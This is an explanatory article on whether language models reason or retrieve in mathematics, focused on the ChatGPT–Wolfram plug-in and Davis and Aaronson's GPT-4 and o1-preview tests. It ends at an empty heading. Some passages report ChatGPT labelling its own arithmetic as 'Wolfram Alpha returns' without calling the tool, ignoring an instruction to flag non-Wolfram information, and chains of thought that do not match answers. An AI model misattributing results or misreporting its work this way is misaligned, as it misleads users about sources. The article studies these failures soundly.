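# Reasoning or retrieval: what lies behind the mathematical skill of language models and of systems such as ChatGPT with Wolfram

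## What it means to reason, to retrieve and to calculate with a tool

A language model is a neural network that its developers train to predict the next piece of text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models, and people ask them mathematical questions ranging from school arithmetic to open research problems. People disagree about how the models arrive at their answers, and usually frame the dispute as a choice between reasoning and retrieval. Retrieval means producing an answer, a formula or a method that the model stored in training or fetched from an outside source. Reasoning, in this dispute, means reaching a result by steps that were not already available as a complete sequence, and a more exact word for it is "derivation".

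The difference matters most when the result is hard to check. Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI at the Santa Fe Institute, explains in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) that people want right answers for the right reasons because they need grounds to trust the next answer too.

### Training and written working

Training begins with a very large collection of web pages, books and computer code. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the network predicts each token from those before it. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the network's internal numbers, called parameters, to make the true next token slightly more probable. To answer a question, the trained model predicts one token, adds it to the text and repeats. In *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Amjad, Shahzad and colleagues (2026)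 see a mismatch between this training, which rewards text that is plausible from one token to the next, and a derivation, which has to be valid from its first line to its last.

A second stage, reinforcement learning, rewards correct results. *(How) Do Reasoning Models Reason?* (Kambhampati, Stechly and Valmeekam, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek applied it to its R1 model. The model receives questions whose answers a program can check, and it writes several attempts at each, showing its working and labelling its final answer. The program scores only the final answer, not the working, and training then makes the successful attempts more probable. The model must already succeed occasionally, because a question on which every attempt fails gives the training nothing to reinforce.

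OpenAI also used large-scale reinforcement learning for its 2024 o1 model, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). People call models trained in this second stage reasoning models. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) outlines a disagreement over whether they are still "just" next-token predictors. That label doesn't distinguish retrieval from calculation, because a network can continue the text "17 times 23 is" with the same token whether it recalls a stored fact or carries out the multiplication.

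A model's chain of thought is the steps it writes out before its answer. In 2022, researchers found that ordinary language models did better on simple logic and mathematics problems when told to go step by step. Reasoning models write out these steps without being told to. Each token a model writes becomes part of the input for the next, so the model can write down an intermediate result and use it later.

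A model's chain of thought may not show how it got its answer. Amjad and colleagues print a word problem about two sisters planting flowers in which the working arrives at 5 flowers each but the last line gives 6. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2025) trained models from scratch on problems whose solution steps a formal solver could check. Models trained on steps unrelated to the problem performed about as well as those trained on correct steps, and better on problems unlike those in training. Models trained only on correct steps still sometimes reached a right solution through invalid ones. These models were purpose-built, so the result does not transfer directly to a large model doing algebra, but it does show that written working can raise accuracy without being a valid argument.

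### Who does the calculating

A tool is a program that the model can call while answering, such as a calculator, a Python interpreter, a search engine or a proof checker. The model writes a request in an agreed format. Software around the model recognises the request, runs the program and inserts the output into the text. The model then continues from there. ChatGPT used the calculating service Wolfram Alpha in this way through a plug-in, a type of connection that OpenAI ended in April 2024, according to *Testing GPT-4-o1-preview on math and science problems* (2024).

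*"Motivated" Numerical Science Problems* (Aaronson and Davis, 2023) includes transcripts of calls to Wolfram. When asked how big a black hole the Earth would make if it collapsed, GPT-4 sent Wolfram the words "Schwarzschild radius of Earth" and reported 8.87 millimetres. The older GPT-3.5, without a tool, gave about 9 millimetres, which a simple web search also turns up.

Another of their questions shows the difference between choosing a method and doing the arithmetic. GPT-4 was asked how far Stirling's approximation, √(2π·10)·(10/e)^10, is from the exact value of the factorial 10! (the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 10). Without tools, it set up the formula correctly and had the right value for 10!, 3,628,800, which appears many times in training text. But it evaluated the approximation as 476,881, when the true value is about 3,598,696. With Python, it used the same formula and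 found the correct gap of about 30,104.

Tool use raises a separate question of whether the model or the tool does the calculating, but answering it does not establish where the method came from. A calculator also cannot correct a formulation error, which is a mistake in turning the question into mathematics. Aaronson and Davis asked how high an airplane must fly before a passenger can notice 10 degrees of the Earth's curvature. The correct answer is about 98 kilometres, but GPT-4 chose a wrong geometrical formula, which Wolfram correctly evaluated to get 66,728 kilometres.

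### From recall to a new idea

"Reasoning or retrieval" is too coarse for most mathematical answers. Someone who looks up a formula and puts new numbers into it has done a little of both. A scale with four levels serves better:

- **Recall of an answer.** The training text contained the question, or a close variant, together with its answer.
- **Recall of a method.** The text contained the procedure, and the model applies it to a new case.
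- **Recombination.** The model joins known results or methods in a way that the sources do not.
- **A new idea.** The solution needs a concept, construction or line of argument that no source supplied even in parts.

One answer can draw on several levels at once. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Reasoning or Retrieval?* by interfering with reasoning models. They inserted a misleading hint into the chain of thought, for example that a reliable expert favoured option B. Separately, they gave the model a false memory by training it to associate a particular question with a wrong answer. Each intervention changed some answers in every setting. When the hint and the false memory pointed to different answers, some responses followed the hint and others the memory. False memories took hold less often in mathematics and logic than in other subjects, in larger models than in smaller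 ones, and in models trained with reinforcement learning than in those trained to imitate another model's output.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the models rely more on reasoning than on memory in mathematics, and the result on false memories supports that. The result on hints is harder to interpret. Mathematical answers were also resistant to the hints, but an answer unaffected by a sentence in the chain of thought may come from sound reasoning or from a model that doesn't use its chain of thought at all. The main tests used open models far smaller than today's best and multiple-choice questions that those models could already answer.

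### The chance that a 100-digit number is prime

Aaronson's questions for GPT-4 in *Testing GPT-4 with math plugins* included the approximate probability that a randomly chosen 100-digit integer is prime. GPT-4 with plug-ins did well on this question. The answer, about 0.4%, can be reached in several ways.

The shortest route to a correct answer is to have seen it before. Aaronson's blog post includes both the question and the answer, so they may be in the training data of any model whose developers have collected web text since August 2023.

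A model can instead recall the prime number theorem. If π(N) stands for the number of primes up to N, the theorem states that π(N) comes ever closer, in proportion, to N/ln N as N grows, where ln is the natural logarithm. Near a large N, then, roughly one integer in ln N is prime. For N = 10^100 the calculation is

ln(10^100) = 100 × ln 10 ≈ 230.26, and 1/230.26 ≈ 0.0043, or 0.43%.

Averaging 1/ln x over all the numbers with exactly 100 digits gives 0.436%, so the shortcut introduces almost no error. This is a short derivation from a retrieved theorem, and it belongs at the second level.

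Suppose now that the number must end in 7. Every prime above 5 ends in 1, 3, 7 or 9, and a further theorem about primes in arithmetic progressions implies that the four endings are equally common in the long run. A quarter of primes therefore end in 7, compared with a tenth of all numbers, so the chance rises by a factor of 2.5, to about 1.1%. Anyone who works this out from the two theorems is recombining them. But number theory texts contain arguments of this kind, and a model that had this one in its training data would only be recalling it. The level depends on how the answer relates to the training data, so it can't be determined from the answer alone.

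The first proofs of the prime number theorem are an example of the fourth level. Jacques Hadamard and Charles Jean de la Vallée Poussin each found one in 1896, using ideas that Bernhard Riemann had introduced. Even in these proofs, there is no sharp line between a new idea and a new use of old ones.

A program can also estimate the share of 100-digit numbers that are prime by counting. It draws random 100-digit numbers, applies a fast primality test such as Miller–Rabin, which has a small chance of error, and divides the number of primes by the number of draws. With 100,000 draws, it should find about 436 primes, and the estimate would usually fall between 0.39% and 0.48%. The program uses no theorem about the distribution of primes. The model contributes the idea of sampling, a familiar method, and the computer carries it out.

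All these methods give the same answer, "about 0.4%". A log of tool calls would show whether a program did the counting, but not whether the model remembered the answer or a theorem.

A model can also reach a correct answer by luck. In a test described in O'Reilly's *ChatGPT, Now with Plugins*, ChatGPT correctly classed a number as non-prime but then listed factors that were clearly wrong. "Not prime" is a safe guess, because the prime number theorem implies that about 97% of 16-digit numbers are non-prime (1/ln 10^16 is about 2.7%).

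### Two positions and what they predict

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, gave the best-known description of one side of the dispute in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024), which says that language models perform "universal approximate retrieval". Unlike a database, which returns exactly what someone put in, a language model rebuilds its text word by word from probabilities, so it can misremember, but it can also produce sentences nobody has written before. Kambhampati compares judging such a system to asking job candidates why manhole covers are round. The first candidates to hear the question had to think, but a good answer today mostly shows that the candidate has studied lists of interview questions.

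In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) took a related view of earlier models. They described a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" without reference to meaning, arguing that its training data consist only of form. Their argument is about language in general and is somewhat weaker for mathematics, where a computer can check a fully formal proof by its form, without understanding the symbols.

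The opposing position is that training produces general methods. No network can store every possible sum, so a procedure that works for all of them is a more efficient way to predict the text, and reinforcement learning on varied problems should favour procedures that carry over to new ones. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) adds that if reasoning is the ability to break a problem down, apply logical rules and reach a correct conclusion, then any system that succeeds at this is reasoning. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that the company's model reasons "like a human would".

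Kambhampati has since moved partway toward the other position. He and his colleagues now describe reinforcement learning as gradually compiling reasoning into retrieval: a checking program picks out the correct attempts, and training turns them into something the model can produce directly. In 2026 he placed reasoning models somewhere between pattern matching and reasoning, but closer to pattern matching. The remaining dispute is over how far the learned methods apply beyond the examples that produced them, and the two positions lead to different predictions about this.

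**Altered problems.** If a model relies on retrieval, its accuracy should fall when the names in a problem change but the logic stays the same, and it may give the old answer after a condition has changed. A model with a general method should handle both kinds of change. Kambhampati's group tested the effect of changing names with Blocksworld, a set of simple puzzles about stacking blocks, and a version that disguised the names of objects and actions. GPT-4 solved 210 of 600 ordinary puzzles and 1 of 600 disguised ones. OpenAI's o1-preview, from 2024, solved 587 and 317. The o1-preview result partly supports both explanations, because its score fell by almost half on the disguised puzzles, but a model with no general method should not have solved 317 of them. Conventional planning software has no trouble with the disguise.

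If a model retrieves its answers, it should be more accurate on calculations that appear often in its training text. GPT-4 fit this pattern when it gave the correct value for 10! but a wrong one for Stirling's formula. If the model applies a general method, its accuracy should instead depend on the number and difficulty of the steps. Rare calculations are often also long, so a fair test compares common and rare inputs of equal length.

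An open problem has no known solution for a model to recall, so a system limited to retrieval should offer the nearest known result instead. In *Testing GPT-4 with Wolfram Alpha and Code Interpreter plug-ins*, Davis and Aaronson (2023) asked for the largest number of 100-bit strings such that any two differ in at least 40 places, then discovered that this is an open problem. With either plug-in, GPT-4 returned a well-known lower bound, 56, although the true value is at least 128. With Code Interpreter, which runs Python, it presented 56 as the exact answer.

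General methods should sometimes produce real solutions, and in May 2026 an OpenAI reasoning model solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question in geometry. Because the problem was open, the model could not have recalled a finished answer. Kambhampati accepts the achievement but disputes the usual explanations of it, so the debate about open problems is now about the upper half of the scale, which covers recombining known ideas and producing new ones.

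### What each kind of evidence can show

Measurements inside a model need controls like any other evidence, even though they may seem the most direct. Nabi (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Directions*, used a small model's internal activity to tell mathematics problems from factual questions with 99.75% accuracy, but a classifier that used only the words of the questions reached 96%. Nabi does not claim to have found the mechanism that produces the answers.

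| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-built tests with plug-ins | Which questions the combined system gets right, and often where an error arose | Whether a right answer came from memory |
| The same model with and without tools | How much of the score depends on outside calculation | Where the method came from |
| Altered and newly written problems | Whether success outlasts familiar names, numbers and wording | Whether a general method or a very broad store of examples explains the success |
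| Searches of training data | That a solution or method was available to the model | Whether the model used it; a failed search can also miss a paraphrase |
| Study of the model's inner workings | Which components an answer depends on, if researchers alter them and the answer changes | Whether larger models work the same way |
| Proofs of open problems | That the model did more than recall a finished solution, provided no earlier one exists | Whether the central idea is new or a recombination, until experts compare it with the literature |

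## How ChatGPT worked with Wolfram

On 9 January 2023, less than six weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Stephen Wolfram proposed linking the chatbot to Wolfram Alpha, a website run by Wolfram Research, the software company he founded. Wolfram Alpha has answered questions typed in ordinary English since 2009. It combines a large database with a computer algebra system, software that follows programmed rules to manipulate formulas exactly.

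### Why Wolfram wanted the link

*Wolfram|Alpha as the Way to Bring Computational Knowledge Superpowers to ChatGPT* (Wolfram, 2023) collected questions that ChatGPT had answered fluently but wrongly. It gave wrong values for the distance from Chicago to Tokyo, 3^73 (a 35-digit number) and the circumference of an ellipse. It also got the integral of x² cos(2x) wrong, and its explanation of the working contained the kind of mistakes a confused student makes. It invented livestock figures for Turkey and cited a relevant source for them. It seemed to recall the right figures for the countries of Central America but ranked the countries in the wrong order, failing at a simple comparison.

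Wolfram argued that such errors come from how language models work. A network trained on many distances between cities can produce a plausible new one, but calculating it reliably requires the coordinates of both cities and an algorithm. He also cited computational irreducibility, the idea that the outcome of some processes can only be found by running every step. He concluded that a larger network would not remove the problem.

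Wolfram's examples are good evidence about ChatGPT in January 2023, but his general argument is weaker. Computational irreducibility implies that something has to run the steps, but a model can run some of them itself by writing them out, as reasoning models do. Irreducibility also does not explain ChatGPT's error in the integral, which a student can solve with two rounds of integration by parts. Wolfram also had a commercial interest, because his company sells the tool he recommended.

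At first he connected the two systems by hand, putting the question about the distance between Chicago and Tokyo to Wolfram Alpha and pasting the result into the chat. ChatGPT then corrected itself. A reader noted in a comment that the essay gave two different Wolfram distances, 6,313 and 6,296 miles. Even an exact calculation depends on which point in each city is used, and the question doesn't specify this.

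### One call, step by step

On 23 March 2023 OpenAI announced plug-ins for ChatGPT, with Wolfram among the first twelve outside partners. A call to Wolfram ran like this:

1. The user switched the plug-in on. OpenAI's software then added a description of it to the model's input, including instructions for phrasing requests.
2. The user asked a question, and the model continued the text with either ordinary prose or a request to Wolfram. No separate program made this choice.
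3. The request contained one query, in English or in code.
4. OpenAI's software passed the query to Wolfram's servers, which computed a result and sent it back as text, sometimes with links to images.
5. The model continued from the enlarged text and wrote the answer.

ChatGPT sent queries in English to a version of Wolfram Alpha for language models. The documentation includes the sample query "10 densest elemental metals". The reply starts with an "input interpretation", which the model can compare with what the user asked. The reply then lists the metals by density, from hassium at 41 grams per cubic centimetre down to iridium at 22.56, and adds a lot of extra data, such as half-lives and abundances in the Earth's crust.

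The model still has to use this reply sensibly. The first eight metals on the list are short-lived artificial elements whose densities are theoretical predictions, because nobody has made enough of them to weigh. Someone asking for the densest metal probably wants the ninth, osmium. Replies are also limited in length, to 6,800 characters by default. In a documentation example that uses the same query with a limit of 500, the ranked list disappears. A model that received the short version would have to supply the ranking from memory. This would be an interface failure, in which the model has the right idea but fails because it calls the tool badly or cannot use the reply.

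The model did not always call the tool when it should have. In one session described in *ChatGPT Gets Its “Wolfram Superpowers”!* (2023), ChatGPT recognised a DNA sequence but sent it to the plug-in only after Stephen Wolfram added "Use Wolfram". In *Q&A from April 17, 2023* (2023), staff at his company said that nobody could force ChatGPT to make a particular call. At the time, the plug-in ran with GPT-3.5, not the newer GPT-4.

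ChatGPT could also present an answer as Wolfram's without calling Wolfram. One participant in the same session, who did not have the plug-in, told ChatGPT to use Wolfram to estimate the total mass of pigs in the Netherlands. ChatGPT multiplied 12.4 million pigs by 100 kilograms, then printed "Wolfram Alpha returns" and the figure 1.24 billion kilograms. The wording of an answer therefore did not show whether ChatGPT had called Wolfram, and users with the plug-in had to rely on a box labelled "Used Wolfram", which they could open to see the actual query and reply.

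### Plain English or exact code

The plug-in had two entry points. The first accepted plain English, even if it was untidy. Wolfram Alpha translated the query into the Wolfram Language, the company's programming language, and ran the result. The second ran Wolfram Language code that the model had written. This was more powerful because a program can chain many operations together, but the code had to be exactly right. For the integral above, the two queries could be "integral of x^2 cos(2x)" and `Integrate[x^2 Cos[2 x], x]`.

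Wolfram's staff wrote the instructions that the model received. For word problems, an early version from Wolfram Alpha told the model to work in steps, turn each step into equations with single-letter variables and send only the equations. This left the hardest part of a word problem, translating it into mathematics, to the language model. *Wolfram ChatGPT Plugin*, a web page that reproduces a longer version, includes instructions to prefer the English entry point unless the task needed code and to leave counting units, such as books and dogs, out of the arithmetic. Some instructions, such as one against underscores in variable names, were in capitals. Wolfram compared writing the instructions to animal wrangling and said that ChatGPT still sometimes did the wrong thing.

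When a call failed, the model could try again after rewriting code that had produced errors, simplifying an English query or switching to the other entry point. In one of Wolfram's examples, ChatGPT sent a query for the size of Mercury, received data on the wrong Mercury and sent another query. If Wolfram Alpha cannot interpret a query, its error message may include other wordings to try.

Sometimes ChatGPT gave up on Wolfram after a failed call and answered on its own, as the staff acknowledged in the Wolfram session. ChatGPT was instructed in the prompt to tell the user about any information that did not come from Wolfram, but it did not follow every instruction in the prompt.

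### Dividing up an integral

Wolfram's software supplied exact calculation, curated data and live data. The model had to interpret the question, choose a calculation and check whether the result answered it. The January integral, which ChatGPT got right with the plug-in, is a simple example.

The model had to recognise a request for an indefinite integral and copy the function correctly. Wolfram Alpha then passed the problem to a function called Integrate. As Wolfram Alpha explains, Integrate does not work the way people do but uses general algorithms, and one common approach starts from the general form of the answer. Here that form is P·sin 2x + Q·cos 2x, where P and Q are polynomials in x with unknown coefficients. Its derivative is

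(P′ − 2Q)·sin 2x + (2P + Q′)·cos 2x,

and this must equal x² cos 2x. So P′ = 2Q and 2P + Q′ = x². Matching the powers of x gives P = x²/2 − 1/4 and Q = x/2, and the integral is

(x²/2 − 1/4)·sin 2x + (x/2)·cos 2x + C.

The model then only had to present the result. The tool had supplied the method as well as the algebra.

The model has more to do if the user instead wants the area between the curve y = x² cos 2x and the horizontal axis, from x = 0 to x = π/2. If the model sends Wolfram the definite integral, the result is −π/4, or about −0.785. The calculation is correct, but an area cannot be negative. The curve crosses the axis at π/4, and the part below the axis makes a negative contribution to the integral. The model therefore has to split the range at π/4 and add the absolute values of the two integrals, which gives about 0.902. If it reports −0.785, it has made a formulation error.

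Other word problems need very little from the model. One example in the instructions concerns a credit card debt of $9,000 at 23% annual interest, with payments of $300 a month. The model only has to pick out the three numbers and label them, because Wolfram Alpha has a repayment calculation built in. For a balance B, a monthly payment p and a monthly interest rate r, the number of months is

n = −ln(1 − rB/p) / ln(1 + r).

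With r = 0.23/12, the debt takes about 45 months to clear. A correct answer here is weaker evidence of the model's mathematical skill than a correct answer to a problem where it had to write the equations.

### Looking up and working out

Wolfram's software produces its replies in different ways, although from the model's side each one resembles retrieval because the text arrives from outside. Livestock numbers come from a database that the company's staff curate, and current temperatures come from live feeds. The distance from Chicago to Tokyo is computed from stored coordinates, and the present distance to Jupiter comes from a predictive calculation.

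Integrate can compute the integral with an algorithm, without a stored answer, although it also uses tables of known integrals. Wolfram's algorithms can be long. According to the company's *Some Notes on Internal Implementation*, its code for applying the Kovacic algorithm to second-order linear differential equations fills more than 60 pages.

A tool can therefore derive an answer instead of looking it up. For the integral, the combined system derived the result, while the language model inside it fetched that result from another program. The derivation followed rules that mathematicians and programmers had written, so it is not evidence that the language model had learned those rules.

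### From the plug-in to the Foundation Tool

OpenAI began opening plug-ins to all subscribers of its paid Plus plan on 12 May 2023, and its own Code Interpreter on 6 July, according to its *ChatGPT release notes* (2026). Code Interpreter stayed in ChatGPT as a built-in feature, for a time called Advanced Data Analysis. In November 2023 OpenAI introduced GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that users can adapt with their own instructions and tools.

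From 19 March 2024, users could no longer start conversations with third-party plug-ins, and they could continue existing ones only until 9 April, according to *Plugin Store and New Chats With Plugins*, a notice on OpenAI's forum. A Wolfram GPT replaced the Wolfram plug-in and expanded on it, as Trott noted in *Guide 5*. OpenAI opened a new Plugin Directory in July 2026, but its plug-ins are packages of apps and skills for particular kinds of work.

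In *Making Wolfram Tech Available as a Foundation Tool for LLM Systems* (2026), Wolfram called the 2023 plug-in a "modest but good start" and launched a broader product, the Foundation Tool. It uses what he calls computation-augmented generation, which adds the results of new calculations to a model's input. He contrasted this with retrieval-augmented generation, which adds passages found in existing documents.

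Customers can get the Foundation Tool packaged with a language model, as a set of components for companies that build their own systems, or through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). MCP is a shared standard for giving models access to tools, so the same service works with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The sequence Wolfram describes for an MCP call is much the same as in 2023: the model identifies a need for computation or data, calls the tool and presents the result. The cloud version is free for limited personal use but handles only single requests. A local version, for people who have Wolfram's software, can keep data between steps and work with files.

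The company advertises these results as free from hallucinations, meaning invented facts or figures. That describes the tool's output better than the final answer, because the language model still chooses the query and writes the text that the user reads. In advertising a session in August 2026, Wolfram (2026) went further and claimed that language models "can write code but can't actually compute". Taken literally, this is wrong, since a model that writes out a long multiplication line by line is computing. The better argument for the tool is that it is more reliable, because a model can make a mistake on any line, while a correctly programmed algorithm gives the right answer every time. How much this matters depends on the model and the problem.

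## Original problems put to GPT-4 with plug-ins, and to o1-preview

In the summer of 2023, Ernest Davis and Scott Aaronson wrote 105 new problems in mathematics and science and gave them to GPT-4 with the Wolfram Alpha plug-in and, separately, with Code Interpreter. Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, was often sceptical of OpenAI's claims. Aaronson, of the University of Texas at Austin, was on leave at OpenAI and more enthusiastic. He called the project an "adversarial collaboration".

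Davis and Aaronson (2023) report in *Testing GPT-4 with Wolfram Alpha and Code Interpreter plug-ins* that they prepared all the questions and answers before testing began. They opened a new chat for almost every problem so that one answer could not influence the next. GPT-4's training data ended in September 2021, so the model could not have memorised these questions with their answers, though it could have memorised the facts and formulas needed to solve them.

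### The problems and the scores

Davis wrote 32 problems for a set called "Arbitrary Numerical". Most need only school or first-year physics and chemistry, but they combine unrelated details and take several steps. One is to find the mass of chlorine gas in a triangular prism of given dimensions, at a pressure of 2 atmospheres and the freezing point of mercury. GPT-4 solved it with either plug-in.

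Davis also wrote 53 "Calculation-Free" questions, which a person with a map and some basic facts should be able to answer without pencil and paper. They are about eclipses seen from the Moon, distances between places, the order of historical events and the orbits of satellites. Aaronson's 20 "Motivated Numerical" problems are questions a curious scientist might raise in conversation, such as how long it would take to send a human genome over Wi-Fi (about four minutes).

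The table also includes the results of Davis's 2024 test of o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. The fractions come from partial credit.

| Set | Problems | GPT-4 with Wolfram Alpha | GPT-4 with Code Interpreter | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary Numerical | 32 | 8.25 | 10 | 24 |
| Calculation-Free | 53 | 30.7 | 34.2 | 48 |
| Motivated Numerical | 20 | 14.3 | 13.8 | 18 |

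The Calculation-Free scores look better than they are because guessing alone would earn about 22.6 points, as 36 of the questions have only two possible answers. With Wolfram Alpha, GPT-4 covered 27% of the distance from the guessing score to a perfect score, and with Code Interpreter 38%.

GPT-4 earned about 70% of the points on Aaronson's problems but less than a third on Davis's numerical ones, although Aaronson's often need more advanced science. Davis and Aaronson found that GPT-4 did best on problems that a single formula could solve. For example, Aaronson asked how long a person falling into the black hole at the centre of the Milky Way would have before reaching the singularity. GPT-4 got the black hole's radius r from Wolfram Alpha, supplied the formula πr/2c, where c is the speed of light, and correctly answered 66.7 seconds.

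The scores alone can't show whether the systems recall methods or derive their answers. Recall would produce this pattern, because a standard formula is easier to remember than a solution to an odd combination of tasks. But the odd combinations also take more steps, so a system that derived everything would make more mistakes on them too.

### Errors in setting up the problem

Davis later wrote about these tests with the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus in *Getting GPT to work with external tools is harder than you think*. They distinguish between failing to translate a word problem into a calculation and failing to use the tools properly. These correspond to formulation errors and interface failures.

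Formulation errors were the bigger problem in the Arbitrary Numerical set. GPT-4 with Wolfram Alpha got no credit on 23 of the 32 problems, and Davis and Aaronson marked 16 of those "misunderstood problem" or "wrong analysis". They warn that such labels, borrowed from grading students, are only suggestive when applied to a machine.

One of the 16 asks for the angle between Sirius and the Sun as seen from the star Vega. Sirius, Vega and the Sun form a triangle. Seen from the Sun, Sirius and Vega are about 158 degrees apart, Sirius is 8.6 light years away, and the distance from Sirius to Vega is 33.4 light years. The law of sines then gives

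sin(angle at Vega) = 8.6 × sin(158°) / 33.4,

which makes the angle about 5.6 degrees. GPT-4 instead took the directions of all three bodies as seen from Earth, worked out two angles between them and subtracted one from the other, to get 0.005 degrees. Its formula did not contain the distances to the stars, on which the answer depends. With Code Interpreter, GPT-4 made no calculation and claimed that the angle varied with the time of day.

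In one problem from the transcripts in *“Arbitrary Numerical” Science Problems* (Davis and Aaronson, 2024), 20 cards drawn from a deck numbered 1 to 60 form an arithmetic sequence, in which each number exceeds the last by the same amount, and GPT-4 must find the probability that this amount is 3. There are 41 such sequences with a difference of 1, 22 with a difference of 2 and 3 with a difference of 3, so the probability is 3/66, or 1/22. With each plug-in, GPT-4 first tried to calculate the chance that 20 random cards would form a sequence with a difference of 3, ignoring the condition that they already formed a sequence. With Code Interpreter it also miscounted the sequences. After a human pointed out the condition, GPT-4 with Code Interpreter correctly listed the three possible differences but assumed that they were equally likely, and answered 1/3.

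GPT-4 could also choose a method that was sound in general but useless for the problem. Another problem was to find the probability that two random points in a sphere of radius 10⁷ are less than 1 unit apart. This is very nearly the volume of a sphere of radius 1 divided by the volume of the large sphere, or 10⁻²¹. With Code Interpreter, GPT-4 wrote a program that drew random pairs of points and counted the close ones. Finding one close pair would take about 10²¹ draws, so the program found none, and GPT-4 answered 0.

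Aaronson asked how much time an airliner would save by flying from New York to Tel Aviv through a straight tunnel in the Earth at its usual speed. GPT-4 with Code Interpreter used a formula for distance along the Earth's surface, labelled the result "straight line" and got 9,115 kilometres. It compared this with a remembered flight distance of 9,100 kilometres and concluded that the tunnel would save no time. It described this as surprising and attributed it to the Earth's slightly flattened shape, although no route can be shorter than a straight line. The correct formula, 2R·sin(d/2R) for a surface distance d and an Earth of radius R, gives about 8,360 kilometres and a saving of about 50 minutes.

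### Lakes, ponds and eclipses

The Calculation-Free questions need very little calculation, so they mostly test the language model. One asks whether two people who each live 10 miles from Lake Michigan can live 100 miles apart. According to *“Calculation-Free” Science Problems* (Davis and Aaronson, 2023), GPT-4 treated the lake as a point and answered that the two could be at most 20 miles apart. The lake is about 300 miles long, so the correct answer is yes. The same argument gave the right answer for Walden Pond in Massachusetts, which is small enough to treat as a point. On a similar question about the Atlantic, GPT-4 with Wolfram Alpha did note that two places on the coast can be thousands of miles apart, but it did not apply this idea to the lake.

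GPT-4 also got credit for bad arguments. In two of the questions, Joe and Beth live 10 miles apart, and Joe is as far from Walden Pond as Beth is from Lake Michigan. This is possible if they are each 1,000 miles away but not if they are each 100 miles away, because the pond and the lake are several hundred miles apart. GPT-4 answered "yes" to both without considering that distance, and so got one right.

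GPT-4 answered the eclipse questions inconsistently. During a total lunar eclipse the Earth is directly between the Moon and the Sun, so an astronaut on the near side of the Moon sees both in the same direction, with the Earth's dark side covering the Sun. GPT-4 chose the right description when the question mentioned the Sun, but chose the Earth's sunlit side when the question mentioned the Earth. It did this in the tests with both plug-ins, without calling either tool. A system working from a single picture of the three bodies should have given the same answer to both questions. The result fits retrieval of separate statements about eclipses better, although faulty reasoning about each question could also produce it.

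### Trouble with the tools

Interface failures often came after the hard part of a problem. One problem was to find the distance in astronomical units (the average distance from the Earth to the Sun) between two stars of 5 and 10 solar masses that orbit each other every four years. GPT-4 with Wolfram Alpha applied Kepler's third law correctly and got 9.29 × 10¹¹ metres. It then needed to divide by 1.496 × 10¹¹ to get 6.21 astronomical units, but eight calls to Wolfram Alpha failed to produce this conversion. Davis and Aaronson gave it three quarters of the credit.

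Some calls failed because of variable names. The Wolfram Language reserves the letter E for the base of natural logarithms. While trying to work out how much antimatter a spacecraft would need to reach the star Proxima Centauri in a year, GPT-4 used E for energy, got an error message, apologised and made the same mistake two calls later. It also sent Wolfram the formula "F = m*a" without giving values for m and a, and got back "a m".

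GPT-4 sometimes called Wolfram Alpha for information it already had. When Aaronson asked how the total weight of uranium ever mined compares with that of gold, it called Wolfram Alpha three times for each metal and got nothing useful. It then supplied both figures itself and answered correctly.

GPT-4 could misinterpret even a correct reply from Wolfram Alpha. When asked for the probability that a random 100-by-100 matrix of zeros and ones is invertible (in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0), GPT-4 sent Wolfram Alpha the right formula and received an exact fraction with a 1,521-digit numerator and a 1,522-digit denominator. GPT-4 shortened this to 4.59 × 10³⁰¹ over 1.59 × 10³⁰², which gives the correct value of about 0.289, but described it as very small and close to zero. Requesting a decimal would have avoided the problem.

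Aaronson also asked for the Shannon entropy, a measure of uncertainty, of a random whole number n that occurs with probability 6/(π²n²). GPT-4 set up the infinite sum correctly, but Wolfram Alpha returned the sum unevaluated because it could not find an exact formula, and GPT-4 did not try to approximate it. When Aaronson and Davis added that they wanted three-digit accuracy, GPT-4 asked Wolfram Alpha for a numerical value and got the right answer, 2.36. The new wording did not help GPT-4 with Code Interpreter, which made an algebraic mistake and concluded that the entropy was infinite.

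Looking up an answer could also work better than deriving one. To find what fraction of space is empty when equal spheres are packed as densely as possible, GPT-4 sent Wolfram Alpha four versions of the query. Wolfram Alpha could process only the shortest, "sphere packing", and returned the known density of 74.05%, so 25.95% is empty. With Code Interpreter, GPT-4 tried to derive the density from a repeating cube of the right size, but it counted one sphere per cube instead of four. It therefore calculated a density of 18.5% and answered that 81.5% of the space was empty.

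### The infinite wavelength

Aaronson's favourite among Davis's problems concerns a process that produces photons, or particles of light. Their energies follow a bell curve with a mean of 2 electronvolts and a standard deviation of 0.01, with negative energies excluded. A photon of energy e has wavelength hc/e, where h is Planck's constant. If p(e) is the probability density, the mean wavelength is

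hc × ∫ p(e)/e de, taken from 0 to infinity.

The density at zero energy has more than 8,600 zeros after the decimal point but is still positive. Near zero, the factor 1/e grows fast enough to make the integral infinite, so the mean wavelength is infinite too. The question includes a warning that the answer is not physically plausible.

The transcript shows that GPT-4 at first set up the integral correctly, but its request to Wolfram Alpha divided by the integral when it should have multiplied by it. Wolfram returned "ComplexInfinity". As Davis and Aaronson note, the error messages suggest that Wolfram had estimated the integral as zero. Its numerical method had probably missed the very narrow peak of the bell curve. Dividing by zero produced the infinity. If Wolfram had correctly found the integral to be infinite, the same request would have given a wavelength of zero. Aaronson's simpler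 account is that GPT-4 sent Wolfram the correct integral, received the infinite result, apologised for a mistake it had not made and tried again several times.

Wolfram's reply was therefore right by accident. GPT-4 correctly wrote that the integral was not converging, but it treated this as a technical difficulty and tried to remove it by changing variables. It did not mention that the answer might be infinite.

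### Calculations that the model did itself

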